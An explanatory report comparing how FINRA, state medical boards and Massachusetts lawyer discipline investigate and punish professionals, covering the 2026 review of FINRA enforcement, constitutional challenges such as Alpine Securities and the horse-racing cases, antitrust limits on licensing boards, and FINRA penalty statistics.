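Rule 8210 lets FINRA demand documents, information and testimony from member firms and the people who work for them. FINRA can't compel customers, banks or other outsiders to cooperate, but it can bar a broker from the industry just for refusing to answer. Courts have generally treated FINRA as a private body, so a broker can't rely on the constitutional right to silence. Lawyers have more protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Spevack v. Klein* (1967) that a state may not disbar a lawyer merely for invoking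 that right.

After gathering the facts, FINRA's examiners or investigators can close the matter, send a warning called a Cautionary Action Letter, pass the matter to another regulator or refer it to the enforcement department. If they refer it to enforcement, a lawyer there may ask for more evidence, then recommends no action, a warning letter or formal discipline. FINRA may choose a warning if the breach hurt no customers, or if the firm has already repaid them. The letter doesn't count as formal discipline, but FINRA can consider it in a later case against the firm or broker.

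If the enforcement lawyers want formal discipline, they first offer a settlement in which the firm or broker accepts FINRA's findings "without admitting or denying them" and agrees to a penalty. FINRA's Office of Disciplinary Affairs, whose staff take no part in investigating or negotiating, must approve the settlement. They check that the law and evidence support the charges and that the penalty fits FINRA's published guidelines and earlier cases. No formal standard of proof applies at this stage.

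If the talks fail, the enforcement lawyers normally describe the proposed charges and main evidence in a phone call and a letter. The accused then has 30 days to argue in writing against the charges. Lawyers call this the Wells process, after a similar procedure at the SEC. The enforcement lawyers can file a formal complaint only if the Office of Disciplinary Affairs approves it.

The overwhelming majority of cases against firms end in negotiation before going that far, according to Eckert and Paredes (2026), two outside experts whom FINRA hired to review its enforcement program. FINRA's rules give the power to approve settlements to the National Adjudicatory Council (NAC), a fifteen-member body with a majority from outside the industry. But for many years the NAC has left that job to the Office of Disciplinary Affairs, so FINRA's employees decide the typical case, with little say from brokers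 or outsiders. In this respect FINRA is less self-regulatory than a medical board.

### Contested cases at FINRA

Industry members play a larger part when a case goes to a hearing, where the panel normally consists of a professional hearing officer and two people who work or used to work in the industry. FINRA's lawyers must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the violation occurred, meaning that it more likely than not did. The panel decides whether the accused broke the rules and sets any penalty, and FINRA publishes the panel's decision.

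Either side can appeal to the NAC, which can also take up a case on its own initiative. An appeal generally puts the penalty on hold. The NAC can increase a penalty as well as reduce it, so it could correct a panel's leniency, which the SEC can't do on review. But Eckert and Paredes understand that the NAC's review subcommittee very rarely calls up a case on its own initiative, which leaves FINRA's lawyers to appeal penalties they think are too light. Any member of FINRA's board of governors can also call a case for review.

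The accused can then appeal to the SEC and after that to a federal appeals court. The court accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, which is a less demanding standard than the one FINRA had to meet at the hearing.

### How a medical board reaches its vote

When a complaint to a medical board looks credible, a doctor who consults for the board usually reads it and advises whether it describes improper practice. If it does, investigators collect patient records, interview witnesses and subpoena documents. A consulting doctor, or a panel made up mostly of doctors, then reviews the results and recommends whether to bring charges. Other doctors therefore have two chances to end a case before any hearing, and neither decision has a formal standard of proof. The case may also end in a private warning letter.

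If the board files charges, its lawyer and the doctor usually try to negotiate a consent order, in which the doctor agrees to a penalty. A hearing is expensive for the board, embarrassing for the doctor, and takes the volunteers who hear the case away from their own patients. But a doctor who expects the board to be lenient at a hearing has little reason to accept a harsh deal, so the board's lawyer may have to settle for a mild one. The board's members then vote on whether to approve the order, unlike the NAC, which doesn't vote on settled cases.

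If the board and the doctor don't reach an agreement, the case goes to a hearing that resembles a trial. In most states the board or a panel of its members hears the evidence, sometimes with an administrative law judge to rule on legal points. In others an administrative law judge hears the case alone and proposes findings and a penalty. The board makes the final decision either way. Most states require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the charge is more likely true than not, but some require clear and convincing evidence, meaning that it is highly probable. The standard can decide a case that rests on a patient's word against a doctor's. A doctor who loses can appeal the decision to a state court.

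### How Massachusetts disciplines a lawyer

Massachusetts divides the work among three bodies under its highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court. The Office of Bar Counsel investigates and prosecutes, the Board of Bar Overseers runs the hearings, and the Clients' Security Board repays some clients whose lawyers have stolen from them.

Most complaints end at intake. The state's assistance program for clients and lawyers processed 3,773 complaints in 2025 and referred about 5% (roughly 190) for formal investigation. In Mississippi, intake staff often find that a client didn't understand what the lawyer was saying, and they can clear up the problem over the phone, so a low referral rate doesn't prove leniency.

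For a minor violation, bar counsel can offer diversion to a lawyer with no prior record. Under this contract-like arrangement, the lawyer might agree to take a course on running a practice, and in return bar counsel drops the matter without discipline. The office set up its present program after noticing in 2023 that it was closing more files with only a warning and a referral for help. David Kluft, an assistant bar counsel, told The Practice that the office would never offer diversion where a consumer was harmed. About 35 American jurisdictions have diversion programs.

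In a more serious case, bar counsel files charges, and the board appoints a hearing committee of two lawyers and one non-lawyer. The committee hears witnesses, and anyone can watch the hearing online. Bar counsel has to prove the charges by a preponderance of the evidence. Most other states and the ABA's model rules require clear and convincing evidence, so on this point Massachusetts makes it easier to discipline a lawyer.

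The committee sends its findings and a proposed penalty to the Board of Bar Overseers, where either side can appeal. The board can reprimand a lawyer on its own, but it needs an order from the court to suspend or disbar one. A single justice usually makes that order, and the full court can hear an appeal.

| Step | FINRA | Medical boards | Massachusetts lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to charge | Enforcement lawyers, with approval from a separate staff office | Usually a consulting doctor or a panel made up mostly of doctors | Bar counsel |
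| Hearing the evidence | A hearing officer and two people from the industry | Board members, or an administrative law judge | Two lawyers and one non-lawyer |
| Standard of proof at the hearing | Preponderance | Preponderance in most states, clear and convincing in others | Preponderance |
| Making the final order | The hearing panel, or the NAC after an appeal | The board | The board for reprimands, the court for suspension or disbarment |
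| Outside review | SEC, then a federal appeals court | State court | The discipline is already under the court |

### What the public can look up

Investors can look up a broker for free on BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database. It covers formal discipline, customer complaints, arbitration claims and lawsuits, although brokers can sometimes get a complaint erased. A separate database contains FINRA's disciplinary actions since 2005. FINRA publishes formal charges when it files them, before they are proved, but keeps investigations and warning letters confidential.

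A patient can usually find a medical board's final orders on its website, but boards often keep the charges private. A consent order may also contain few details of what happened, because the doctor helped to negotiate the wording. Boards know much more than patients do. The FSMB alerts them within 24 hours when another state disciplines a doctor, and its records go back to the early 1960s.

The National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database, holds records of malpractice payments and of discipline by hospitals. Hospitals, medical boards and some insurers can search it, but patients can't. The records are incomplete because hospitals don't report every doctor they should. One argument for keeping patients out is that a malpractice payment is poor evidence of bad care. An insurer may settle a weak claim because of the terms of the policy, sometimes without consulting the doctor. That is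 a real concern, but customers' complaints about brokers can be just as weak, and BrokerCheck shows those to everyone.

State directories list public discipline against lawyers, but many states also allow private reprimands, which future clients won't find there. Massachusetts calls its private version an admonition. In Mississippi, an appeal can make a private case public, which gives lawyers a strong reason to accept a private reprimand.

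### An invented example: three thefts

The following cases are invented. Their outcomes are plausible, but different facts or another state's rules could change them. In each case, a professional takes $60,000 from an 80-year-old with early dementia, who doesn't notice.

The broker persuades his customer to sign three transfers to an account that he secretly controls. His firm's software flags the third one. FINRA's rules let a firm put a temporary hold on a withdrawal if it reasonably suspects someone of exploiting an older customer, but the money is already gone. The firm fires the broker and reports him to FINRA, which uses Rule 8210 to demand his bank statements. He refuses, because a prosecutor could use them against him. FINRA offers a settlement in which he accepts a permanent bar for refusing to cooperate. He signs it, so FINRA never has to prove the theft. The bar appears on BrokerCheck,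 and no member firm can employ him. The firm repays the customer. Examiners then ask why a supervisor approved the first two transfers, and the firm pays a fine to settle that case.

The doctor borrows money from her patient, saying that her clinic needs a loan, and never pays it back. Nobody routinely checks a doctor's dealings with patients, so nine months pass before the patient's daughter finds the canceled checks and complains to the medical board. The consulting doctor sees nothing wrong with the treatment but thinks that borrowing from a confused patient may be unprofessional conduct. Investigators obtain the medical file, which shows that the doctor had diagnosed the patient's dementia herself before she asked for the loan. The doctor hires a lawyer and offers to repay the money in installments. The board's lawyer isn't sure how the members would vote after a hearing, and agrees to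 a consent order with a six-month suspension, an ethics course and two years of probation. The board approves it by eight votes to three. It publishes the order on its website, citing "a financial boundary violation", and the neighboring state where the doctor also holds a license gets an alert the next day. She is back at work within the year. The board has no fund to repay victims, so if the installments stop, the daughter will have to sue.

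The Massachusetts lawyer is holding $60,000 from the sale of her client's house and spends it on her office rent. A check from the client account bounces, and the bank reports it. Bar counsel demands the account records, which show where the money went. She isn't eligible for diversion because the client lost money, and the court suspends her while the case continues. The hearing committee finds that she took the money deliberately, the Board of Bar Overseers recommends disbarment, and a justice orders it. Massachusetts courts normally disbar or indefinitely suspend a lawyer who deliberately takes a client's money and leaves the client without it. She can't apply for reinstatement for eight years. The Clients' Security Board repays the client.

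Routine checks catch the broker and the lawyer even though neither victim complains. The case against the doctor depends on the daughter. If the patient had lived alone with no close relatives, the board would probably never have heard of it.

### The 2026 review of FINRA's enforcement

In July 2025, FINRA asked Paul Eckert, a law professor, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, to look for ways to improve its enforcement program. Their report, published on June 30, 2026, makes 24 recommendations and draws on dozens of meetings with FINRA staff, member firms, defense lawyers, state regulators and investor advocates. Eckert and Paredes did not audit past cases, analyze case data or consider whether FINRA should do more or less enforcement. The report is therefore a good guide to what people dislike about the procedure, but not to whether FINRA's penalties are too harsh or too light.

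Accused firms would gain most from the proposed checks on investigators. A firm that thought a Rule 8210 demand was excessive could take it to a neutral decision-maker, such as a hearing officer or a former judge, after complaining to FINRA's head of enforcement. To discourage delaying tactics, FINRA could charge a fee and penalize frivolous challenges. Firms would also learn more about the suspected violations when a case was referred, and could read transcripts of all witness testimony before responding to proposed charges. Enforcement lawyers would generally stay out of meetings with a firm during routine examinations. Eckert and Paredes argue that having these lawyers present makes an ordinary inspection feel like a prosecution, which leads firms to hire outside lawyers and makes problems harder to fix informally.

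FINRA has no fixed time limit for bringing a case. Eckert and Paredes want it to follow the federal limits for charges based on federal securities law, and they suggest five years for most others, with exceptions and perhaps a longer limit for fraud that costs customers money. Brian Rubin, a defense lawyer, says in The Daily Upside's *New FINRA Report Aims at Making Enforcement a Little Less Painful* that some cases have involved conduct from ten years earlier. Such delays are unfair because people forget and records disappear. But the new interval between examinations is six years, so if a low-risk firm broke a rule a few months after one examination, a five-year limit could expire before the next, unless surveillance or a complaint revealed the problem or an exception applied.

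Penalties in settlements could fall as well. FINRA's guidelines give a range for each type of violation, but its enforcement lawyers sometimes demand far more from mid-sized and large firms, citing earlier settlements, according to WilmerHale's *Report From FINRA Enforcement External Review*. WilmerHale is a law firm that advises companies in such cases, so it has an interest in lower fines. Eckert and Paredes recommend that FINRA not rely mainly on earlier settlements to justify exceeding the range. They would also give firms credit for cooperation that is less than "extraordinary" and let FINRA handle a larger number of minor violations through a simplified procedure, which now has a maximum fine of $2,500.

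Under another proposal, FINRA would reconsider whether its staff should keep approving settlements or return some of that work to the NAC. Returning it could bring in more outsiders, but also more people from the industry, who hold nearly half of the NAC's seats.

FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, welcomed the report and promised to draw on it, but did not commit to every recommendation. FINRA had made several related changes by the day of publication, according to its *Enhancing Enforcement* (2026). FINRA now offers firms a meeting at the time of referral, updates them at least every 90 days and contacts them before most Rule 8210 demands. Rubin expects FINRA to adopt virtually all of the recommendations in some form.

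Investor advocates had already been complaining that FINRA was moving in the wrong direction. The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, gave evidence to a House subcommittee in March 2026, almost four months before the report came out. Its president, Michael Bixby, described growing concern about self-regulatory organizations, and PIABA (2026) said FINRA's actions contradicted its mission of protecting investors. In its material for Congress, PIABA accused FINRA of "running into the arms of the securities industry" and asked for legislation to increase public oversight.

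The recommendations do little to answer that criticism. Most would give accused firms more information, more meetings or better grounds for a lower penalty, and none would let a customer challenge a decision to drop a case. The most useful idea for customers is in a footnote, where Eckert and Paredes suggest that FINRA could periodically review past matters, including some that never led to formal action. This could show whether FINRA had closed cases it should have pursued.

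## How much government supervision does the law require?

The Constitution and federal antitrust law both set a minimum for government supervision. The Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private body such as FINRA, and antitrust law limits how far a state can leave a market to a board made up of competitors, as many medical boards are. Both limits mostly protect people whom these bodies punish or exclude, and they offer little help to a customer or patient who thinks a case ended too leniently.

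### The private nondelegation doctrine

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may exercise government power only under the authority of public officials. The classic case, *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), concerned a New Deal statute that let coal producers and miners' representatives set maximum working hours. Once producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal had agreed on hours with representatives of more than half of its miners, those hours bound every company in the industry's code, and no official had to approve them. A company that stayed out of the code paid a heavy tax. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the competitors they bound.

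Congress then tried a different design for the same industry. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Citing that decision, the Justice Department's lawyers Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) stress in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* that the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance" and that the commission itself set the prices.

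The Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service, and a private non-profit company helps to run it. The Court found the company "broadly subordinate" to the FCC because the company must follow the FCC's rules, anyone it has wronged can ask the FCC to review the matter afresh, and the FCC makes the final decisions.

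None of these cases was about a private body that prosecutes people. A commission can check a proposed coal price before anyone has to pay it, but by the time the SEC reviews a FINRA penalty, the broker may have spent years under investigation. Courts now disagree about whether a final review is enough.

### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

In 2019 FINRA charged Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City. In March 2022 a hearing panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money, traded without authorization and charged unfair prices. The panel ordered Alpine to be expelled, to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and to stop the misconduct, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine appealed to the NAC, which put the expulsion on hold but not the order to stop the misconduct. Alpine could have challenged that order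 before the SEC but chose not to, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*. It sued FINRA in October 2022 instead.

The following April, FINRA concluded that Alpine had violated the order more than 35,000 times by charging customers over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions. It opened an expedited proceeding to expel the firm. An expulsion ordered this way would take effect at once. Alpine could ask the SEC to suspend it, but the SEC didn't have to agree, and a suspension would not decide whether FINRA was right.

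On November 22, 2024, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, barred FINRA from carrying out such an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it or the time for seeking review had run out. Winning at the SEC later can't bring back a business that expulsion has closed. The court wrote that review after the fact "will almost always be too little too late" (quoted in Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review*). All three judges agreed on this point.

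The majority ruled only on whether Alpine would probably win, and only on expedited expulsions of firms. FINRA could still hold the hearing. The judges said they were not questioning penalties that the SEC had already affirmed, and they suggested that barring an individual might be different, since a person can find other work during an appeal. FINRA then changed its rules so that the SEC reviews an expedited expulsion before it takes effect.

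Judge Justin Walker, who wrote separately, would have stopped the whole proceeding. FINRA opens investigations, demands records and negotiates settlements without asking the SEC, and Walker did not think a review at the end could make up for this. His objection is serious because most FINRA cases settle, so nobody appeals them to the SEC. But the SEC approves most of the rules that govern FINRA's investigations, inspects its files and can punish it for failing to do its job. If the Constitution requires officials to supervise each case as it happens, the SEC would have to approve charges or settlements, and FINRA would lose much of the speed that is supposed to justify having it.

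The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and the case went back to the trial court. On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight counts. She held that FINRA is a private body subordinate to the SEC "at every turn", and that the Constitution's rules on appointing officials and on due process therefore don't apply to it. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that Howell had no power to decide the eighth count, which claimed a right to a jury, because that claim belongs directly in an appeals court. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reported the following week that Alpine planned to appeal.

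### Too private or too public

Alpine argued that if FINRA is private, the SEC must supervise it much more closely, and that if it is part of the government, the Appointments Clause applies. Under that clause, the President appoints federal officers with the Senate's consent, though Congress can let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser ones. No one in government appoints FINRA's governors or hearing officers. Judge Walker thought FINRA would probably lose either way and compared its hearing officers to the SEC's in-house judges, whom the Supreme Court has treated as federal officers since 2018.

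FINRA's lawyers, McConnell, Johnson and colleagues, argued in their 2025 *Brief in Opposition* to the Supreme Court that FINRA is private because the government chooses none of its governors and gives it no money. They added that American brokers have disciplined one another since the Philadelphia Stock Exchange was founded in 1790, long before the SEC existed, and that courts used to treat the exchanges as private clubs.

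That history helps FINRA less than it seems to, because a broker could choose whether to join a club. According to the same brief, until 1983 a brokerage could stay out of FINRA's predecessor and accept direct regulation by the SEC. Congress then abolished that option, partly because of what it would cost the SEC to do the job equally well. Since then, federal law has made expulsion far more damaging than losing a club membership.

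FINRA's stronger argument that it is private rests on who picks its governors. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the passenger railroad, as part of the government for purposes of free speech because Congress had created it for public ends and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which polices auditors, is nominally a private corporation, but the SEC appoints its members, and in 2010 the Court treated them as federal officers. If reformers had the SEC appoint most of FINRA's governors, the public would therefore gain more control over FINRA, but FINRA would find it harder to claim that it is private.

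The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a group that litigates against federal agencies, objects in *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) that FINRA "cannot claim to be both" private and governmental. But FINRA doesn't need to be both. The nondelegation doctrine depends on whether officials have the final say, while the test for a government body depends largely on who created it and who runs it. A body can therefore satisfy the doctrine and still count as private if the SEC can overrule it without running it, which is roughly how Howell saw FINRA. The range between too little government control and too much is narrow, though, and judges can disagree about where FINRA falls. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* notes that Walker had written earlier in the case that the government controlled FINRA's activities "from start to finish". That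 is hard to reconcile with his later complaint that FINRA enforces the law unilaterally.

The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* raises a different objection. It argues that anyone who holds a continuing position and significant federal power is an officer, whoever employs them, because otherwise Congress could escape constitutional limits by setting up a corporation. On that reading, FINRA's private status would no longer protect it from the Appointments Clause, but courts have so far mostly asked whether a body is public or private before asking how much power its leaders have.

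Courts have not settled whether FINRA can fine people without a jury, and FINRA has reason to worry about the answer. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury if the SEC seeks fines. Eric Smith, who owned most of a brokerage firm but had never registered with FINRA, argued that FINRA had no power over him. He lost in a federal appeals court on June 16, 2026, but the judges ended by raising doubts about cases without juries, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reported that by October another broker had asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA can impose fines through its in-house procedure. More supervision by the SEC would not solve this problem, because the SEC has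 no juries either.

### The horse-racing cases

The courts' sharpest disagreement about private enforcement concerns horse racing. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Five of its nine governors come from outside the industry. Congress modeled the arrangement on securities regulation, but the FTC could only approve or reject the authority's rules, while the SEC can also rewrite FINRA's. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in November 2022 because the FTC lacked that power. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC nearly the same power as the SEC.

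The amendment settled the argument over writing rules, at least in the appeals courts, but not the argument over enforcing them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told three appeals courts to reconsider the law in light of *Consumers' Research*, and two of them had ruled again by June 2026.

| Appeals court | Power to write rules | Power to enforce them | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Constitutional since the amendment | Unconstitutional | June 11, 2026 |
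| Sixth Circuit | Constitutional | Constitutional | December 17, 2025 |
| Eighth Circuit | Constitutional | Constitutional | 2024; the Supreme Court ordered it to reconsider |

The racing authority can search premises, demand documents, and fine or suspend trainers. Someone it punishes can ask an FTC judge to decide the case afresh, and the commission itself can then do the same. The Sixth Circuit thought this was enough supervision, especially because the FTC can rewrite the rules on how the authority investigates. The Fifth Circuit replied that the FTC's review of a penalty comes too late, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

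Sauer and colleagues defend the authority with an example in which it penalizes a jockey for using the whip too often, based on a race video. An FTC judge can watch the same video and reach a different conclusion, so in practice the authority has only made a recommendation. This argument works well for whip penalties but less well for an unannounced search of a stable, which no later review can undo, though the FTC approves the rules for searches in advance.

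The government chose an easy example because one valid use of the enforcement provisions is enough to defeat the challengers' claim. The challengers in these cases want the courts to throw out the provisions entirely, so they have to show that the provisions can never operate lawfully. The Sixth Circuit left harder questions for a case about an actual investigation. A Supreme Court victory for the government could therefore leave it largely unclear how much supervision a search or a subpoena needs.

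The Fifth Circuit's decision is less of a threat to FINRA than it first appears. The judges noted that the SEC can enforce the rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration and remove its governors, and that the FTC has none of these powers over the racing authority. The FTC does have more control in one respect, because the authority's rules never take effect without its approval, whereas a FINRA rule can take effect without the SEC's approval if the SEC misses a deadline.

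An unused power to change rules may also satisfy the doctrine without protecting anyone. The Cato Institute complains that the racing authority's rules are just as binding as before unless the FTC decides to change them. Courts can push a supervisor to consider seriously whether to use its power. A D.C. Circuit panel recently ruled that the SEC was wrong to give a "boilerplate" refusal when a brokerage asked it to abolish FINRA's arbitration rules, according to Mealey's *D.C. Panel Says SEC Must Better Explain Denial Of FINRA Rulemaking Petition* (2026). The SEC may still refuse the request if it explains why.

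In August 2026 the government and the racing authority each asked the Supreme Court to reverse the Fifth Circuit. Oklahoma and its allies had already asked it to reverse the Sixth Circuit. Sauer and colleagues urged the justices to take the Fifth Circuit case and hold the other until they had decided it. The petitions were still pending at the end of August. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the law remains in force in most of the country. Other litigation blocks enforcement in Louisiana and West Virginia.

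### Trump v. Slaughter and the supervisor's independence

The nondelegation doctrine assumes that the supervising officials answer to someone. The Supreme Court changed whom they answer to, and how directly, on June 29, 2026, when it decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress had allowed the President to remove FTC commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and the Court held, six to three, that this protection is unconstitutional. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld the protection in 1935 (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts left room for such protection in offices without executive power, and gave the Federal Reserve and the federal courts as examples (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

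The reasoning also covers the SEC, because it investigates and prosecutes. The securities statutes never explicitly required a President to have a reason for dismissing an SEC commissioner, but courts and presidents had long assumed this requirement. A President can now dismiss the officials who supervise FINRA and the racing authority because of a policy disagreement.

The President's power to remove SEC commissioners helps FINRA's defenders. If the Constitution requires private enforcers to answer to elected leaders, FINRA now does so through the commissioners. But the same power lets a President press the SEC to overturn a penalty against a political ally, or to have FINRA pursue an opponent. FINRA's own governors are now better protected than the commissioners who supervise them, because the SEC can remove a governor only for serious misconduct. That protection would become a constitutional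 problem if a court decided that FINRA was part of the government.

*Slaughter* concerns the federal executive branch. State law determines when a governor can remove members of a medical board, and the President does not control the state courts that supervise lawyers.

### Who has to give due process

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law. It applies to medical boards because they are state agencies, and to lawyer discipline because the state's courts run it. It also applies to a compulsory state bar, even one that looks like a private association, because the bar uses the court's power.

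In 1968 the Supreme Court reversed an order barring a lawyer from practice in a federal court because the state disciplinary board had added a charge after he testified. The Court held that lawyers must know the charges before they defend themselves. It was more permissive about medical boards that combine roles. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) it held that Wisconsin's board could both investigate a doctor and judge the case, unless there was evidence of actual bias or an unusually high risk of it.

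Professionals on a disciplinary board can be disqualified from judging competitors if they have a financial stake in the outcome. Alabama's optometry board, which only independent optometrists could join, brought charges against optometrists who worked for a chain of shops. Driving out the chain would have sent customers to the board members' practices. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court that this interest disqualified the members from hearing the case. The rule doesn't address ordinary sympathy for a colleague.

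Courts have generally refused to apply these constitutional duties to FINRA. The duties apply only if the government is responsible for the particular act, for example because prosecutors told FINRA to question someone on their behalf. Heavy regulation of a private company is not enough. In hearings the practical difference is fairly small, because the Securities Exchange Act separately requires FINRA to provide a fair procedure. It matters more in investigations, where a broker who stays silent can lose their career.

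The Constitution binds the SEC and the federal courts when they review FINRA's actions, but their review can be slow. Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, spent four years in FINRA's process and then four more waiting for the SEC to decide his appeal. FINRA reconsidered part of the case and the SEC reviewed it again, which added another two years. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which supports Black in a federal appeals court, argues that such delays violate due process. The group opposes the whole system, but it is right to object to the delays, because a right to review is worth much less if the review takes longer than most people could afford to stay out of work.

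### The teeth-whitening case

Antitrust law gives states a different reason to supervise their licensing boards. Competitors who agree to shut out a rival normally break federal law. But since 1943 the Supreme Court has exempted a state's own decisions to restrict competition, so a board's exemption depends on whether its decision counts as the state's own.

Six of the eight members of the North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. The other two were a dental hygienist and a member of the public appointed by the governor. Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and many of the board's dentists earned substantial fees from it. By about 2003, people without dental licenses were offering the service at lower prices in salons and shopping malls. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about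 harm to customers.

State law did not say whether whitening teeth counted as practicing dentistry. The board could have asked a court to decide. Instead, starting in 2006, it sent at least 47 letters on official letterhead telling whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practicing dentistry without a license was a crime. The board also wrote to mall operators, urging them to expel whitening kiosks, and persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn salons. The non-dentists stopped offering the service. No elected official or independent agency had reviewed the campaign.

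In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the board claimed the state's exemption from antitrust law after the FTC found that it had broken that law. The Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. When a controlling number of a board's decision-makers are active in the market it regulates, the board is exempt only if it carries out a clear state policy to restrict competition and the state actively supervises it. Calling the board a state agency made no difference, because its members had the same private incentives as any other group of competitors.

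Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the board was a state agency and that the exemption should have ended the case. He also asked what a "controlling number" was. The phrase most naturally means a majority, but a smaller group could also control a board if the other members usually defer to it. The Court's majority did not answer, and the FTC's staff later advised in guidance that a minority can be enough.

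### What counts as active supervision

The state doesn't have to run the board from day to day, but its supervisor must review the substance of a decision that restricts competition, as well as the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change it. The supervisor can't compete in the same market. The state must also use its power of review, not merely have it. On this point antitrust law requires more than the nondelegation doctrine, which has often been satisfied by an unused power to overrule.

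<br>

A Texas dispute shows that review by courts and legislatures can fall short of the supervision the law requires. In 2015 the Texas Medical Board adopted a rule that generally made doctors see a patient in person before prescribing by telephone or video. Teladoc, a company that sells remote consultations, sued under antitrust law. The board pointed out that courts could review its rules and that the legislature periodically reviewed the board itself. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case, because neither kind of review let an official reject or change a rule just because it was bad policy. The legislature ended the dispute in 2017 by passing a law that allowed more remote care.

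Losing the exemption doesn't mean that a board has broken the law. Someone must still prove that its decision unreasonably harmed competition, and taking one dishonest doctor's license rarely does. The FTC's staff has said in guidance that a board can ban fraud and deceptive advertising without raising antitrust concerns. The antitrust risk comes mainly from rules and campaigns against whole groups of competitors. A board that lets a dangerous doctor keep practicing hasn't restricted competition, so the active supervision requirement gives the state no legal reason to review lenient decisions.

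Several states responded by adding a reviewer. Oklahoma's governor ordered boards in 2015 to send certain licensing decisions to the attorney general. Georgia gave its governor the power to block boards' rules, and Mississippi created a commission of the governor, the secretary of state and the attorney general to review them. Ohio assigned the job to an existing office that examines the effects of regulation on business. Most states did not take control of the boards away from practitioners, though doing so would have removed the need for active supervision.

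Lawyer discipline is safer from antitrust suits because a state's highest court counts as the state itself. The Supreme Court held this in *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977), though it struck down the advertising ban in that case on free-speech grounds. The court's protection doesn't automatically extend to the bar. Two years earlier, in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar*, the justices had refused to protect a schedule of minimum legal fees that the bar helped enforce but the state had never required.

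FINRA's protection from antitrust claims comes from federal securities law, and it also depends on government review. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas broker, Harold Silver, sue the New York Stock Exchange under antitrust law because the exchange had made its members cut off their telephone connections with him without giving him a reason or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that kind of decision at the time, so nothing in the securities laws took the place of antitrust law. In 1975, the year Congress expanded the SEC's powers, the Court held in two cases that the SEC's authority over fees and share sales shielded the securities industry from antitrust claims.

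## How well does FINRA protect investors?

FINRA bars about 200 people a year from the brokerage business and publishes detailed records on the people who remain. Researchers have used these records to show that brokers with a history of misconduct are much more likely than others to commit misconduct, and that many who lose their jobs find new ones in the industry. Some of those who leave keep selling financial products under the oversight of state insurance regulators. The research is much less clear about how investors would fare without FINRA.

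### How much FINRA punishes

FINRA's *Key Statistics* covers 2020 to 2024. The 2025 figures come from FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) and *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. Disgorgement means giving up the profits of a violation, and restitution means repaying customers.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 | – |
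| Fines and disgorgement (millions) | $60.7 | $97.9 | $64.4 | $103.2 | $75.6 | $77.6 |
| Restitution (millions) | $25.2 | $47.0 | $26.2 | $7.5 | $24.0 | $17.1 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |

FINRA barred 187 people in 2025, about three in every 10,000 registered representatives. It spends the fines it collects on things like surveillance technology, staff training and investor education rather than giving them to victims. Its operating budget assumes that it will collect no fines.

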